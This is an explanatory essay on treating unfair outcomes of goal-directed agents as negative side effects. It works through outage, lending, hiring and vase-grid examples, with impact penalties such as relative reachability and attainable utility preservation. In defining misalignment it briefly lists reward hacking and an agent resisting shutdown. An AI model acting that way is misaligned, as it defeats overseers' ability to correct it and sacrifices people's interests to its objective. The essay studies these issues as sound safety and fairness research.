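# Treating unfair outcomes as negative side effects of goal-directed agents

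## Agents, objectives and two kinds of harm

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions to achieve an objective. Even when it succeeds, it can cause harm along the way that the objective neither specifies nor accounts for. AI safety researchers call such harm a negative side effect. Research on algorithmic fairness is concerned with automated decisions that leave some people or groups worse off than others without good reason. The two fields developed mostly separately, but an agent can cause both kinds of harm at once, and both seem to arise because its objective does not take the affected people into account.

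That resemblance suggests treating unfair outcomes as a kind of side effect and using the same tools on them, chiefly impact regularizers, which subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when it changes the world. No single paper states and defends the whole idea, but parts of it appear in several lines of work. A group at the University of Toronto, which worked first on side effects and later on fairness, comes closest. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argued that an agent should consider how its actions affect the wellbeing of others around it.

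### Decisions as a Markov decision process

Both fields can express their problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of a sequence of decisions. An MDP has a set of states $S$ (the situations that can arise), a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$ and a reward function $r$. At step $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It receives a reward $r_t(s_t, a_t)$, a single number, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P_t(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything about the past that matters.

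A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state or, if the agent may randomise, a probability to every action. For a problem with a fixed number of steps $H$, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a policy as the expected total reward from step $t$ to the end:

$$V_t^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{H} r_k(s_k, \pi_k(s_k)) \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

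An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. If a task has no last step, designers usually multiply a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so that the sum of rewards stays finite. A designer who knows the transitions and rewards can compute a policy by planning. Otherwise the agent has to learn one by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning.

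*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) gives the example of a power plant that supplies several neighbourhoods. The state records the price of power, how much each neighbourhood demands and whether it is being supplied. The plant can raise or lower the price, and when demand exceeds what it can generate, it can cut off any set of neighbourhoods. The reward combines the costs of interrupting service, charging more than the power costs to generate, and storing surplus power.

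A reward function of this kind puts every outcome, good or bad and whoever it affects, on one numerical scale. As Nashed and colleagues observe, the agent will then always accept a bad outcome now in exchange for enough later reward. The list of states also causes trouble because it grows exponentially with the number of things the designer tracks, which is a reason to leave out whatever the task does not strictly require. For example, if the model has no variable for backup generators, the plant cannot distinguish a neighbourhood that has them from one that does not.

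### What makes a system goal-directed

An MDP describes a problem. How much of an agent the system solving it is comes down to degree, on the account that Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) give in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They name four features, and the more of them a system has, particularly in combination, the more agentic it is:

- Underspecification: the system can accomplish a goal without anyone spelling out how.
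- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or makes predictions a long way ahead.

A person compiling a literature review with a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues do not count them as agents because the robots' actions affect only the product they are making. Their account of agency does not concern consciousness or moral agency, and people remain responsible for the harm a system causes, even when it is called an agent.

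*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, later adopted the four features almost word for word, while noting that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) drew partly on the same account to select 30 widely used products, and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four. Researchers have also begun to measure goal-directedness separately from ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) infers a model's capabilities from its performance on subtasks, then measures how far the model uses them on the whole task.

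These features would make unrequested harm more likely. Underspecification leaves the system to choose how to reach its goal, and the harm comes from the means it chooses. Directness of impact removes the person who might have noticed a problem, such as the same street going dark again. Chan and colleagues add that decisions that look trivial individually can together do lasting damage that is hard to repair. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States.

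### Side effects and externalities

Work on side effects usually starts from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. In its example, a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If knocking the vase over is quicker, the robot will probably do so. In MDP terms, the reward is the same whether the vase is whole or broken, so the policy that breaks it is optimal.

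Amodei and colleagues put the general point this way: an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". Indifference is enough for serious damage. If the vase has zero weight in the objective, then even a tiny gain on the task is worth a broken vase, and the same goes for anything else with zero weight. The designer could add a penalty for the vase, but then there are the electrical sockets and the walls, and nobody can list everything. Hence the appeal of a general remedy that discourages disruption as such. The paper also gives a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average, namely that the existing state of things may reflect human preferences, so that disturbing it tends to make it worse. (This reason looks weaker where the existing state suits some people much better than others.)

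*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) attributes side effects to the agent's model of the world. Agents act on models that ignore parts of their environment, and some incompleteness is inevitable in a complex setting. The vase might be in the state but missing from the reward, or missing from both, in which case a penalty computed from the state would not account for the breakage.

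The 2016 paper's most useful remark for fairness is that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which are harms to people who had no part in the decision or transaction that caused them. Amodei and colleagues write, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." On this view, the broken vase matters because somebody wanted it whole. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues quote the remark and add that what is good for one agent may be bad for another.

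When harm falls on people, we can ask who bears it and whether others bear less. Amodei and colleagues did not ask this. Their introduction lists fairness, privacy and security as concerns about AI that are separate from the accidents the paper studies. The paper therefore supports moving from physical disruption to people's interests, but it does not address how harm should be spread among people.

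### Three definitions of fairness

Fairness research began largely with one-off decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. In this example, $\hat{Y}=1$ is the favourable decision, $G$ indicates which of two groups the applicant belongs to, and $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the favourable decision to be equally likely in both groups:

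$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=1)$$

Equality of opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires the same equality only among people who would repay:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=0, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=1, Y=1)$$

Individual fairness, from *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, requires that similar people get similar treatment, in the sense that for any two people $x$ and $y$

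$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

where $d$ measures how much the two differ for the task at hand, $M(x)$ gives the probability of each decision for person $x$, and $D$ is a distance between probability distributions.

Demographic parity and equality of opportunity are forms of group fairness, which requires some rate or average outcome to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Each of these definitions has a known weakness, as does individual fairness. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and accepting unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match. Hardt and colleagues point out that parity also rules out a perfectly accurate prediction if the groups repay at different rates. Equality of opportunity permits accurate prediction, but checking it requires knowing who would have repaid, which a lender never learns about the people it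 turned away. Individual fairness requires someone to supply the measure $d$, and Dwork and colleagues count justifying such a measure among the most challenging parts of their framework. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) trained agents on simulated hiring and fraud detection and observed that group and individual fairness do not necessarily imply one another.

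An agent makes many decisions, but the definitions above cover one at a time. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) still describes much of the literature as focused on binary classification, and cites a survey that names "fairness over time" as a gap. Researchers who study decisions that change people's later circumstances commonly use an MDP, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) used one in *Fairness with Dynamics*, in response to a finding that fairness rules can make unfairness worse when they ignore the later effects of decisions. Their reward $r$ measures how well things go for the decision-maker, for example a bank's profit. A separate function $\rho(s,a)$ measures how well things go for the individual, for example whether the bank offered a loan. Demographic parity then requires the expected total of $\rho$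 over time, with later outcomes discounted, to be the same for both groups.

This separation is helpful because it shows where the two kinds of harm might overlap. The objective of an agent that maximises $r$ doesn't include $\rho$ unless someone adds it, much as the robot's reward left out the vase. Is a difference in $\rho$ between groups then another negative side effect? If it is, would a penalty designed to prevent broken vases reduce it?

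### The outage example

The power plant example is small enough to work through by hand. Nashed and colleagues ask how the plant should decide which neighbourhood to cut, and note that their MDP might interrupt service more often in neighbourhoods with a particular demographic. When supply falls short on an actual grid, operators shed load, deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the whole system from collapsing. In *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024) warn that the most cost-effective way to shed load may be biased across locations, especially in emergencies or where part of the network is congested.

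The version used from here on is much simpler than a real grid, and its numbers are illustrative. An operator serves two neighbourhoods of equal size, Riverside and Hilltop. In each of ten heat waves, the operator must cut power to one of them. Cutting Riverside costs the operator 1 unit and cutting Hilltop costs 2. Power returns the same day. In the past, the operator made 8 cuts to Riverside for every 2 to Hilltop.

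This problem is an MDP with ten steps, two actions, and a reward of $-1$ or $-2$ at each step. Power returns the same day and the costs never change, so a cut in one heat wave doesn't affect the costs or choices in the next. The optimal policy is therefore to take the cheaper action every time. If the operator cuts Hilltop $k$ times, the total cost is $(10-k) + 2k = 10 + k$.

| Pattern of cuts | Riverside | Hilltop | Cost to operator | Difference in outage rates |
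|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest policy | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 percentage points |
| Past practice | 8 | 2 | 12 | 60 percentage points |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The even split is the only one of these patterns that satisfies demographic parity over the ten heat waves. Equality of opportunity gives the same answer, because a cut affects the whole neighbourhood. If the households with the strongest claim to power are those where somebody relies on electrical medical equipment, they lose power exactly as often as their neighbours. Individual fairness depends on whether a Riverside household and a Hilltop household count as alike. If they do, with $d = 0$, both must face the same chance of a cut, which the operator could arrange by tossing a fair coin in each heat wave, at an expected cost of 15.

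Riverside could be cheaper to cut for many reasons, some of them innocent. But Nashed and colleagues point out that a model can be completely accurate about a neighbourhood's power supply and still reflect past neglect of its infrastructure, which may correlate with race. The operator's costs don't account for that neglect or for what an outage does to people in the heat. The even split would cost 5 units more than the cheapest policy, and nothing in the reward justifies the difference. A penalty on side effects could justify it only if ten outages in the same place count as a side effect.

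## Is unfairness a side effect, a means or part of the goal?

The idea that ten outages in Riverside amount to a side effect rests on an argument with two premises:

1. The agent's objective leaves out how burdens fall on different people.
2. An agent that optimises an objective tends to sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out.

If both are true, unfairness arises in much the same way that a vase gets broken. No paper makes exactly this argument, but several defend one of the two premises.

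### Support for the premises

The best general case for premise 1 comes from economics. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. A contract that specified the right reward for every action in every circumstance would align an employee perfectly with an employer, but nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. They argue that designers of reward functions face similar limits, so misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". On this view, it is normal for a designer never to have thought about how outages would fall across a city.

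Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also write that fairness and bias in machine learning are "fundamentally alignment problems". This claim is close to the side-effect framing but weaker, because they call an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant people. That definition covers negative side effects, biased decisions, reward hacking and an agent's resistance to being shut down, so a biased decision can be an alignment problem without being a side effect.

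For premise 2 there is a theorem. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, supposes that people value $L$ attributes of the world and that the agent's objective increases with only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. If optimisation settles on a final state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k$$

where $b_k$ is the lowest value that attribute $k$ can take. Roughly, the agent keeps moving resources away from attributes that earn it nothing and towards those that earn it something.

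The outage example is similar. The operator gains nothing by splitting the outages evenly, and the lowest-cost policy produces the largest possible gap. But this depends on the costs. If cutting either neighbourhood cost 1 unit, every split would cost 10, and the operator would do as well by tossing a coin as by always cutting Riverside. So premise 2 needs to be qualified, because omitting fairness from the objective reliably produces unfairness only where fair treatment raises the agent's costs.

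Including an attribute in an agent's objective does not guarantee that the agent will protect it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the same model to agents that care about all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which optimising the agent's objective is still catastrophic. A fairness term in the reward could therefore fail if it had the wrong weight or shape.

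Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, bring the two premises together in a definition of externalities. They imagine a well-meaning company that chooses settings $\theta$ for its system. The company cares about its own utility $U(\theta)$ and about the benefit to society, but it has only its own estimate of that benefit, $\hat{B}(\theta)$, and the true benefit is $B(\theta)$. It first discards any settings that it could improve on one measure without losing on the other, then picks whichever of the rest has the highest $\hat{B}$. Call its choice $\theta^*$, and call the choice it would have made using the true benefit $\theta^\circ$. The system causes a negative externality if

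$$\Delta B = B(\theta^*) - B(\theta^\circ) < 0$$

Suppose the outage operator's $\hat{B}$ counts only the total number of cuts. Every split has ten cuts, so all splits score the same on $\hat{B}$ and the operator picks the cheapest. If the true benefit falls by 1 for each percentage point of difference between the neighbourhoods, then $B(\theta^*) = -100$, $B(\theta^\circ) = 0$ and $\Delta B = -100$. This is probably the clearest way to write the side-effect view of unfairness in symbols.

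Kulynych and colleagues show that, for a certain class of functions, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in $\hat{B}$, so large errors do disproportionately more harm than small ones. One way to get $\hat{B}$ wrong is to misunderstand the people the system deals with. For example, a policing application might equalise the rate of mistaken patrols across regions and still leave minorities over-policed. Another is to leave people out. A home-rental platform could accept guests from every group at equal rates while disrupting the lives of neighbours who never use it. The usual group fairness definitions don't cover this harm, because they compare only the people the system makes decisions about.

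A shorter paper by the same group, *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018), gives the most direct support for treating unfair outcomes as side effects. It lists seven common externalities of systems that optimise, including reward hacking, harm to non-users and an "unfair distribution of errors". The last of these arises when an algorithm does well overall by favouring the most likely answer and so misclassifies minorities.

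The answer also depends on whose objective we mean. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system's goals are consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, where they are consistent with society's and take into account everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, Ted builds a résumé-screening tool that he wants to be free of racial bias. He removes race from the data, but the tool picks it up from names, addresses and colleges, and its decisions are still biased. They count this as a failure of direct alignment because Ted didn't get what he wanted. Later they list unfair discrimination against job and loan applicants as an externality, which makes it a matter of social alignment. Both classifications seem right to me in the abstract, because a biased tool can either defeat its operator's aims or serve them while harming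 other people.

### When the objective is indifferent to who bears the cost

To call the outage gap a side effect, we need a way to tell side effects from outcomes the agent intended. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect.

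The test applies to a single decision, but choosing a whole policy counts as one. Compare the operator's cheapest policy with the even split. If the even split were also guaranteed to cost 10, the operator would be just as happy with it, so the operator intends the saving. If the even split were also guaranteed to leave a gap of 100 percentage points, it would still cost 15 and the operator would still prefer the cheapest policy, so the gap is a side effect.

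The way the outages add up is a side effect, but each individual outage is a means to the operator's goal, because cutting off Riverside reduces demand and so protects the rest of the grid.

Calling the gap a side effect doesn't excuse it. Ward and colleagues note that their test captures direct intent, while the legal notion of indirect intent also covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. An operator who can see that Riverside will lose power ten times out of ten would indirectly intend that outcome.

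### When unequal treatment helps the agent

When a lender uses an applicant's group to predict whether they will repay, the unequal treatment is a means of making money. The difference is easier to see in a causal influence diagram, which is a graph of a decision problem with three kinds of node: decisions, utilities (what the agent is trying to maximise) and everything else. Arrows stand for causal influence, and an arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent observes that variable before deciding.

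For a small lending problem, with invented numbers, the arrows are:

```
group -> district -> repayment -> profit
district -> loan decision -> profit
gender -> loan decision
```

The lender earns 10 units if a borrower repays and loses 30 if the borrower defaults, so a loan is worth making only when the chance of repayment exceeds 75%. Residents of the North district repay 90% of the time and residents of South 70%, because North has steadier jobs. Half the applicants belong to group 0 and half to group 1. Group determines district for 60% of people, who live in North if they are in group 0 and in South if they are in group 1. Another 20% would live in North whatever their group, and the remaining 20% would live in South. So 80% of group 0 live in North, compared with 20% of group 1.

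The lender sees each applicant's district and gender, but not their group. Its best policy is to lend in North and refuse in South, so it approves 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. The groups' repayment rates differ much less, at 86% and 74%.

Under the definitions in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), a policy responds to a variable if changing that variable, and letting the change affect everything downstream of it in the diagram, would change the decision in at least some circumstances. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. In this example, group has a response incentive because some people in group 1 would have lived in North and got the loan if they had been in group 0.

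The link to fairness goes through counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's sensitive attribute had been different. Write $o$ for what the lender observes, $g$ for the applicant's actual group and $D_{g'}$ for the decision that would have followed had the group been $g'$. A policy is counterfactually fair if, for every decision $d$ and every combination of $o$, $g$ and $g'$ that can arise,

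$$\Pr(D_{g'} = d \mid o, g) = \Pr(D = d \mid o, g)$$

The lender refuses an applicant from group 1 who lives in South, so the applicant's actual chance of a loan is 0. In group 1, 80% of people live in South, and 60% live there because of their group. There is therefore a $60/80 = 75\%$ chance that, as a member of group 0, this applicant would have lived in North and received the loan. The two sides of the equation are 0.75 and 0, so the policy is counterfactually unfair.

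Everitt and colleagues prove that, in any problem with a single decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. If group membership has a response incentive, a lender must give up some profit to be counterfactually fair. If it doesn't, at least one optimal policy is counterfactually fair.

The lender sees gender, so an unfair policy is possible, but in this diagram gender carries no information about repayment and an optimal lender can ignore it. The theorem lets us check a diagram for response incentives by deleting the arrows into the decision from any observation that adds no information about the agent's utility, given everything else the agent observes. A response incentive is possible only if a directed path from the attribute to the decision remains. Here the path from group through district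 remains, but the one from gender doesn't. The diagram alone can be enough to rule out an incentive, but confirming one requires the actual probabilities. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, so a badly trained model could still discriminate by gender for no gain.

The obvious remedy is to hide the district, which is what Everitt and colleagues recommend in a similar example about predicting students' grades from their high school. That works here, at a price:

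| What the lender sees | Best policy | Group 0 approved | Group 1 approved | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District | Lend in North | 80% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Neither district nor group | Lend to everyone | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Group | Lend to group 0 | 100% | 0% | 2.2 |

When the lender can see the district, learning the applicant's group doesn't increase its return, because the district already contains everything relevant to repayment. But if the district is hidden, learning the group would raise the return from 2.0 to 2.2, so any new data that correlates with group could bring the problem back.

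A rival to the response-incentive test, from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), is whether the agent would do better if it could observe the sensitive attribute. The paper applies this test to the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. One university might use an applicant's choice of department only to fill the right number of places, while another might use it as a covert way to admit fewer women. In both, gender influences admission through the choice of department, but only the second university has an incentive to find out an applicant's gender. The lender that sees only the district has no incentive to discriminate by this test, but it does by the response-incentive test.

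### Response incentives and control incentives

The other concept in *Agent Incentives* is the instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent can affect its utility by influencing a variable. On the diagram, this requires a path from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. For instance, a system that recommends posts can have a control incentive on its users' opinions if changing those opinions leads to more clicks. A response incentive runs the other way, from the variable to the decision. The lender has no control incentive on group, because a loan decision can't change which group someone belongs to.

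Everitt and colleagues point out that control incentives exclude side effects. Even if every optimal policy changes a variable in a particular way, there is no incentive to control that variable if it has no effect on utility. This defines a side effect fairly exactly, and Ward and colleagues show that their notion of intention has the same graphical criterion. The vase fits this definition, and so does the gap in outages, which every optimal policy produces even though the gap itself adds nothing to the operator's utility.

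The gap in loan approvals fits as well, because the lender makes money by avoiding defaults and has no use for the gap. The lender still differs from the operator, because the complaint against a lender that refuses people because of their group is usually also about the rule it applied to each person, and that rule is the means by which it earns its profit. Whether unfairness is a side effect therefore depends partly on whether we locate it in the pattern of outcomes or in the treatment of each person.

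The outage example has no variable for the residents' race, and its costs are fixed. If race had led to the kind of past neglect that Nashed and colleagues describe, and that neglect had made Riverside cheaper to cut, there would be a path from race to the operator's decision. Race could then have a response incentive too.

### When the target is biased

In a third kind of case, the agent's target is itself unfair. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, describe a model that learns to imitate the scores reviewers gave to job applicants. Each applicant has a degree in either maths or statistics, and both degrees are worth 5 points. The reviewers unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the applicants with maths degrees, and women make up 80% of those with statistics degrees.

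If the model's only input is the degree, its most accurate predictions are 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics. It scores statistics lower because more women have that degree, even though it is just as good. Men then average 5.36 and women 4.64, a gap of 0.72, compared with the reviewers' gap of 2. If gender were also an input, the model's best predictions would be 6 for every man and 4 for every woman, reproducing the whole bias. The agent becomes less fair as it gets better at its task, because the task is to agree with the reviewers.

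It would be odd to call biased hiring a side effect. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) do describe it as an externality, but they attribute it to error, meaning a false assumption such as that past hiring data are free of bias. They distinguish error from ignorance, where the designer lacks a full picture of the system. Their example is a company that staggers visits to the water cooler to save time and doesn't realise how much its employees value the conversation.

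The distinction matters because the same remedy can help in one case and do harm in another. Ashurst and colleagues also consider a model that predicts the result of a fair final music exam from an earlier test that underrates talented women. Men and women pass the final exam equally often, but a model that predicts pass or fail from the earlier test alone predicts a pass for men 5 percentage points more often. If a model that predicts probabilities is also given each student's gender, it can correct for the faulty test, which removes the gap in average predictions. For women who passed the earlier test, the predicted probability of passing the final exam falls slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903. Giving the résumé model information about gender would instead increase its gap from 0.72 to 2.

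Biased targets can also be hard to spot. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a model that predicts car accidents from people's addresses. Race influences where people live, and address influences how many accidents get recorded but not how many happen. In this example, race has a response incentive. But some critics object that counterfactual fairness rules out decisions that depend on race only through a reasonable factor such as address, so the paper suggests counting a problem as unfair only if the agent would also gain from observing race. The accident model doesn't count as unfair under this test, because it already has the address and would gain nothing from observing race. That seems wrong if the accident records are skewed.

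A goal can be harmful even when its burdens fall equally. Overdorf and colleagues mention a credit-scoring system tuned to spread sub-prime loans fairly, and a ride-hailing company that pays every group of drivers the same suppressed wages. AI safety researchers often describe such harms as accidents. Overdorf and colleagues object that this overlooks the possibility that a company chose its objective deliberately.

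If it did, offering the company a better penalty term would be of little use. The group instead proposes protective optimization technologies, which people affected by a system can use against it without the company's cooperation. Some people already improvise them. Residents have reported false road closures to the navigation app Waze to keep traffic off their streets, and Uber drivers have switched off their apps together to push up fares.

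### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination law makes a similar distinction between treatment and outcome. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) explains that direct discrimination in EU law means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts certain people at a particular disadvantage without justification. The rough American equivalents are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

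At least in Europe, the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination does not correspond to the distinction between what an agent intends and its side effects. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) notes that disparate treatment requires discriminatory intent, whereas direct discrimination requires no moral wrongdoing and so covers more cases. Campbell and Smith, in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (2023), likewise criticise the view that the distinction is about intention. They suggest that discrimination is direct when the decision-maker regards a person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of treating them badly.

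On this account, the lender that sees applicants' groups and refuses group 1 discriminates directly, assuming the law protects the characteristic. It may not be hostile to anyone, but it treats membership of the group as a reason to refuse. The outage operator applies a neutral rule of cutting power wherever that is cheapest. If Riverside's residents mostly belonged to a protected group, the natural claim would be indirect discrimination, and the operator could try to justify its rule by the costs it saves.

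The lender that sees only the district is harder to classify. EU courts treat some proxies as equivalent to the characteristic. In *Dekker*, the court held that a decision based on pregnancy was a decision based on sex, because the two are inextricably linked. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* proposes that a model discriminates inherently if it contains a criterion with such a link and treats somebody less favourably by applying it. In the lending example, a fifth of each group lives in the district associated with the other, so the link is strong but much weaker than the one between pregnancy and sex, and the claim would more likely be for indirect discrimination. Lawyers have tended to classify algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, but *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) argues that some forms in widely used systems may be direct discrimination.

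### The reply that every case is a misspecified objective

A defender of the framing could answer that these distinctions don't matter much, because a correct objective would solve all three problems. The operator's reward leaves out how outages are distributed, the lender's leaves out the wrong of refusing people because of their group, and the résumé model has the wrong target. In each case the objective differs from what people value, which is all that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mean by misalignment.

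Describing unfair outcomes as side effects is reasonable, and it rightly blames the objective rather than malice in the agent. But it offers little guidance on what to do. A penalty for side effects can only discourage effects that are incidental to the goal. It might work on the outages. It is less useful when a lender refuses a loan, because a refusal can leave the applicant's circumstances unchanged. It has no obvious bearing on the résumé scores, where somebody needs to correct the target.

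The word "misspecified" also implies that somebody meant to specify something better. Korinek and Balwit make a related point with two versions of a story. Mark builds a system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In the first version, he is dismayed, and the problem is that he set too narrow a goal. In the second, he finds out and carries on. The software may be identical in both, but in the second the system does what Mark wants, and the conflict is between him and everyone else.

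A designer who wants to serve everyone still has to decide what that involves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that any coherent measure of social welfare requires collective judgements about which values to pursue, so some people will always find the result misaligned with their own values. Somebody in Hilltop might reasonably ask why the operator should spend 5 more units to give Hilltop five outages. If people disagree about what a fair distribution would be, there is no agreed objective for the operator's reward to depart from.

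## How impact penalties work

An impact penalty seems to avoid this disagreement, because the designer doesn't have to say what a good outcome would be. The penalty discourages change in general, and the task reward has to justify whatever changes the task needs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

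$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action. The baseline $s'_{t+1}$ is the state to compare it with, for example the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference into a number, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much that number counts against the task.

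Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to an outright ban because some tasks require irreversible actions. For example, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, so a ban would stop it from making one. With a suitable penalty weight $\lambda$, the agent will break the eggs but won't break a vase to arrive a second earlier.

### Relative reachability

The first deviation measure depends on which states the agent can still get to. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

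$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $y$ is three steps away and $\gamma_r = 0.9$, its reachability is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If no policy ever gets there, it is 0. When $\gamma_r = 1$, distance stops mattering and $R$ is the best available probability of ever reaching $y$.

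A simple penalty would be $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The maximum with 0 means the agent is penalized for states that have become harder to reach but not rewarded for states that have become easier to reach.

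A grid of six squares is enough to show the calculation:

```
start   vase    goal
floor   floor   floor
```

A robot moves one square at a time and breaks the vase if it enters the vase's square. It earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. Without a penalty, the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase, because that route takes two moves and earns 8, while the detour along the bottom row takes four and earns 6.

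There are 11 states. In five, the vase is intact and the robot is in one of the other squares. In the remaining six, the vase is broken and the robot can be in any square. With $\gamma_r = 1$ and the robot standing at the start as the baseline, all 11 states are reachable, because the robot could still break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, only six are reachable, so $d_{RR} = 5/11$. This penalty, multiplied by $\lambda$, applies to both moves of the direct route, which now earns $8 - 10\lambda/11$. The detour keeps all 11 states reachable and still earns 6, so it is better whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 2.2.

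With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the robot would also receive a small penalty for moves it can undo. Stepping onto the vase would incur a penalty of about $0.37\lambda$, and stepping down onto the detour would incur about $0.05\lambda$, because some states would then be one move further away.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will get the reward wrong and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the right reward depended on. Nobody knows the right reward in advance, so attainable utility preservation (AUP) protects the agent's ability to pursue a set of other reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random.

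Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the discounted total the agent would earn under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator keeps the units of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the result.

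Suppose the robot on the grid has two auxiliary rewards and a discount factor of 0.9. $R_1$ is 1 on every step that the vase is intact, and $R_2$ is 1 on every step that the robot is in the starting square. If the robot stays put forever, the discounted sum of each reward is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

| First action | $Q_1$ (vase) | $Q_2$ (start) | Penalty, as a multiple of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
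| Step onto the vase | 1 | 9.1 | 0.495 |
| Step down | 10 | 9.1 | 0.045 |

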